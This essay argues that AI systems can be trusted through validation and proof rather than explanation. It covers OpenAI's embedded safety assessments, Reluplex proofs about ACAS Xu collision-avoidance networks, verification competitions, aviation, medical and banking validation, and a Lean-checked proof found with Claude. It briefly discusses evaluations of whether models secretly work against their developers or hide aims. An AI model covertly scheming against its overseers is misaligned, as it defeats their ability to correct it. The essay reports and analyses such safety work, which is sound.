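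OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access too. The pilot programme OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

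| Assessor | What it examines | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, versions saved during training, and relevant training data | It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
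| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Models' internals | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited written reasoning | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

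Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

Goodfire's task is to analyse models' internals, so its work comes closest to what Casper and colleagues mean by white-box access. Judging by the auditing experiments, the training data and saved model versions that Apollo will see may be at least as useful for finding a hidden aim. The restrictions on publishing are harder to defend. If Transluce finds a problem in an internal-only model, it cannot tell the public, although Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise in such models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and it plans to publish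 its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

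## Verifying an aircraft collision-avoidance network without explaining it

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small neural network never produces a given output for any input in a given range. This is called formal verification, a branch of formal methods, and it can rule out a fault completely, whereas months of study may not rule out a hidden aim in a language model. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

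### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu started as a very large table covering combinations of seven facts about an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. For every combination, the table holds a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which was too much for existing aircraft computers, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

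Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. They made 45, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has five inputs, five outputs, 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes, and they performed as well as the table in simulations.

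But a network also computes an answer for every situation between the table's entries, and nobody has looked at them all. Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out a bad answer in a situation they missed. One alternative is to avoid networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shrinks the table into a kind of flowchart of yes/no questions, in the spirit of Rudin's advice to prefer models that people can read.

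### Two cases for every unit

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for proving properties of the networks without changing them. To prove a property, the program searches for a counterexample, an input in the allowed range whose output violates the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Weighted sums are easy to search. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, either finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions or shows that none exist. The difficulty is that each unit replaces a negative total with zero. If z is the unit's total, there are two cases:

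active: z ≥ 0, and the output is z

inactive: z ≤ 0, and the output is 0

Once the program has picked a case for every unit, only linear conditions remain. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the program cannot try them all.

A network with two units shows how a single split can be enough. Its input x is an aircraft's distance from its planned course, negative to the left and positive to the right:

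A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, −x)

output = A + B

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the output is at most 2. We therefore consider separately the cases where A is active and inactive, which also settles whether B is active. If A is active, x is at least zero, so B is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If A is inactive, x is at most zero, so the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the proof is complete.

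The same thing happens in larger networks. Reluplex first lets units break the rule temporarily and tries to repair them. It splits a unit only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about a tenth of the units, each of the others had only one possible case left.

They illustrate their method with the same two-unit network and say it always returns its input unchanged. It actually returns the input's absolute value, so their description is wrong for negative inputs. The mistake doesn't affect their worked example, which uses only inputs between 0 and 1, but it suggests that a network can be easier to verify than to describe.

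### What the program proved

One property is that the networks should never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Katz and colleagues defined this situation as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks it applies to, in just under eight hours altogether. Results for other properties were mixed.

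| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
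| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | False |

In the last case, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the property that failed on 35 networks, the developers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice.

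The proofs cover infinitely many situations, but they do not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. The head-on property checks only that the network does not give an absurd answer. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and even a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees a second. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with work on whether following the advice prevents collisions. They also warn that their program rounds its numbers, so they cannot guarantee that its results are correct.

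This verification did not require anyone to explain the networks. Katz and colleagues consider the structure of large networks incomprehensible to people, and they did not try to find out what any of the 300 units represents. The formal methods that Boiten describes depend on verifying meaningful parts one at a time, but Reluplex works on the whole network at once. It did need a precise statement of what the network must not do.

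### The size of networks that tools can handle

Verification tools have improved greatly since 2017. An annual competition now allows them 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu property, whereas the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network in the 2025 round was an image classifier with 138 million weights. It was still the largest in the 2026 round, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

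These are the sizes of the test problems, and the questions about the largest network are narrow, with some covering only whether changing a single pixel could change the label. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, are harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 weights and two or three layers, because the contributors deliberately made them small. A large language model has more than a million times as many weights.

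Even image classifiers trained to be easy to verify can be difficult to check. One of them labelled 85% of its test images correctly. For 60% of the images, the tool that won both competitions proved that the label was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to two steps out of 255. For another 14%, it gave no result within 1,000 seconds.

Users also have to trust the tool. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input, but a report that a property holds is usually harder to check. The 2025 competition therefore included problems with well-hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that wrongly claimed a proof. Such checks matter more now that AI writes these tools. The runner-up in 2026 was a program that two researchers made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

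### No formula for a harmful answer

Faster tools would not be enough to verify that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, because nobody can write that property down as Katz and colleagues did for a head-on encounter. They could use distance and speed, which are inputs to the network, whereas harm depends on what the words mean, who reads them and what that person does next. A nurse and someone planning a suicide might ask for the lethal dose of a medicine in the same words, so the text alone does not determine whether the answer is harmful.

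One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, shows how much gets lost in translation. It deals with two problems, harmful medical advice and chatbots that do not admit to being machines when asked. Its makers went through these steps:

1. They took a sentence from a set that people had already sorted into two classes.
2. They produced variants with the same meaning, using typing errors, changed words and rewrites by a language model.
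3. Another language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contained all the variants.
5. The tools then had to prove that a small classifier puts every point in the box into the right class.

Such a proof covers the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, but neither of the language models. The box contains points that correspond to no sentence, and an unusual rewording may fall outside it. Ladner and colleagues mention that verified classifiers could serve as filters for larger systems. That may be useful, but a proof about the filter does not show that people chose the right examples of harm.

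A developer could instead use a second network to define harm and try to prove that the chatbot never writes anything the second network flags, but the specification would then include all of that network's mistakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, makes the more ambitious proposal of proving safety relative to a mathematical model of the world. This would at least make the assumptions explicit, but somebody would still have to write a model that includes the nurse and the person in danger. Formal specifications are more realistic for rules about a system's actions. For example, "No payment without a second approval" is precise, and ordinary software can enforce it.

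### What the European aviation regulator wants

Aviation regulators need a way to approve networks that no tool can fully verify. Conventional aviation software has to be traceable, which means engineers can show which requirement each piece of code fulfils, but nobody can match a network's individual weights to requirements in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed *learning assurance*, which moves much of the scrutiny to the data and the training. Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen.

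In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared conditions. The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, controls on data quality and selection, and monitoring in use. The agency takes this approach because, it says, nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process that produced it.

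EASA also wants explainability, and its guidance distinguishes what engineers and accident investigators need from what a pilot needs during a flight. The proofs about ACAS Xu would count towards robustness, but an operator could not learn from them why the aircraft had just turned left, nor could an investigator learn which training examples had caused a bad turn.

EASA has begun turning these ideas into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation. The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and covers both AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements depend on how much authority a system has and how badly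 a failure could affect safety. This proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London uses medicine to argue that good evidence of performance can matter more than an explanation. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients accept these drugs because studies show that they work.

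London's second point is that explanations in medicine are often wrong, so relying on them can be dangerous. For example, patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats. That would have satisfied a doctor who demanded an explanation for prescribing them. The danger was revealed only by a trial from around 1990, in which 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

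*Beyond Explainability: The Case for AI Validation* (2025) proposes regulation based on a similar idea. It classifies systems separately by how valid their outputs are and how well people can explain them. It argues that regulators should prioritize validity, particularly where an explanation is technically impossible or too expensive. Regulators would require testing before and after deployment, independent audits and common standards, and liability rules would give companies a reason to take part.

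This is sensible for a system that reads X-rays, if the tests resemble its actual use. It is less satisfying for a refused loan applicant. If a bank proves its network is right about 95% of applicants, she still doesn't know whether she is among the other 5%, and the judgment in CK's case entitles her to more than an error rate.

Medicine also has stronger evidence than most AI developers. A drug trial gives the treatment to some patients and not to others, but developers often test a network only on old records. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 in which models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. This was true in the records because doctors sent such patients straight to intensive care. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the prediction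 to send asthmatics home would have endangered them. Researchers noticed the problem because one of the models consisted of readable rules. The neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided against using them because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

### How bank supervisors validate models

Banks had to validate their models long before they used large neural networks. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from American supervisors, divides validation into three parts. Somebody independent of the developers checks whether the model's design is sound, the bank monitors the model in use, and it compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

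Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline explicitly includes AI and will apply to federally supervised banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. From a model's design to its retirement, institutions must keep track of it, rate its risk and apply tighter controls if the risk is higher. They must also consider explainability, among other things, in proportion to the risk.

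Bank supervision therefore still relies partly on explanation as well as testing. Checking whether a design is sound means asking why the model should work, which becomes the hardest part with a neural network. A reviewer can ask why the bank uses postcodes at all and whether its past borrowers resemble its new applicants. She can answer both questions without reading the network's weights, but she cannot confirm that the network uses the postcode as its developers intended.

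### When the world no longer resembles the test

All validation depends on future cases resembling the test cases. When they differ, performance can fall, as it did for a widely used American program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for how reliably the program ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, where 0.5 is guessing. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, it scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The program was a fairly simple weighted sum, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. Validation did find the fault, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the program.

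An explanation can help predict such failures. In 1971, John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain but also protect the stomach. His discovery explained why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. Someone who knows only that a network has worked so far has no similar way to predict which changes will make it fail.

Attackers are a harder problem for London's comparison, because they look for inputs that testers missed, whereas headaches do not adapt to aspirin. Penicillin is a better parallel, since it passed its early tests but its use then caused resistant bacteria to spread.

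Formal proofs do better here, since the proof about head-on encounters covers every input in the stated range, no matter who chose it. But an attacker can supply inputs outside that range or deceive the sensors. If a false signal puts the intruder aircraft a mile to the left of its real position, the network may give advice that is correct only for the false position.

### A proof that nobody had to read

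In November 2026, mathematicians accepted, for excellent reasons, a result from an AI that nobody could explain. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and determines how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that there was no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than a year and a half.

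A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. They had checked four things:

- The statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
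- Every step is valid. Lean's own checker accepted the proof, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with a proof that they can never accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. He used Claude Code to help run his checks, so an AI from the same company also took part in the checking. Other people got the same verdict on their own computers, so this does not weaken the result.

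The proof's correctness does not depend on Claude's honesty or reasoning. If Claude had guessed, misunderstood the problem or tried to deceive Alpöge, a false step would have failed the check. Nobody needed a map of Claude's features or a faithful chain of thought. The only software the mathematicians had to trust was the checkers, which are small programs that people can understand.

This kind of trust extends to the proof but not to Claude, which might still make false claims about other things. Katz and colleagues, by contrast, proved something about the networks themselves, for every input in a range. Both results depended on a statement that experts could agree on before the computer started work. An AI might one day write flight software with a proof that the software meets its specification, and a regulator could check that proof without knowing anything about the AI. No one can check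 medical advice or a summary of a loan application this way until someone can state exactly what makes the advice good or the summary fair.

Mathematicians still want an explanation, though they no longer need one to believe the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to the work that will explain the proof's new ideas.
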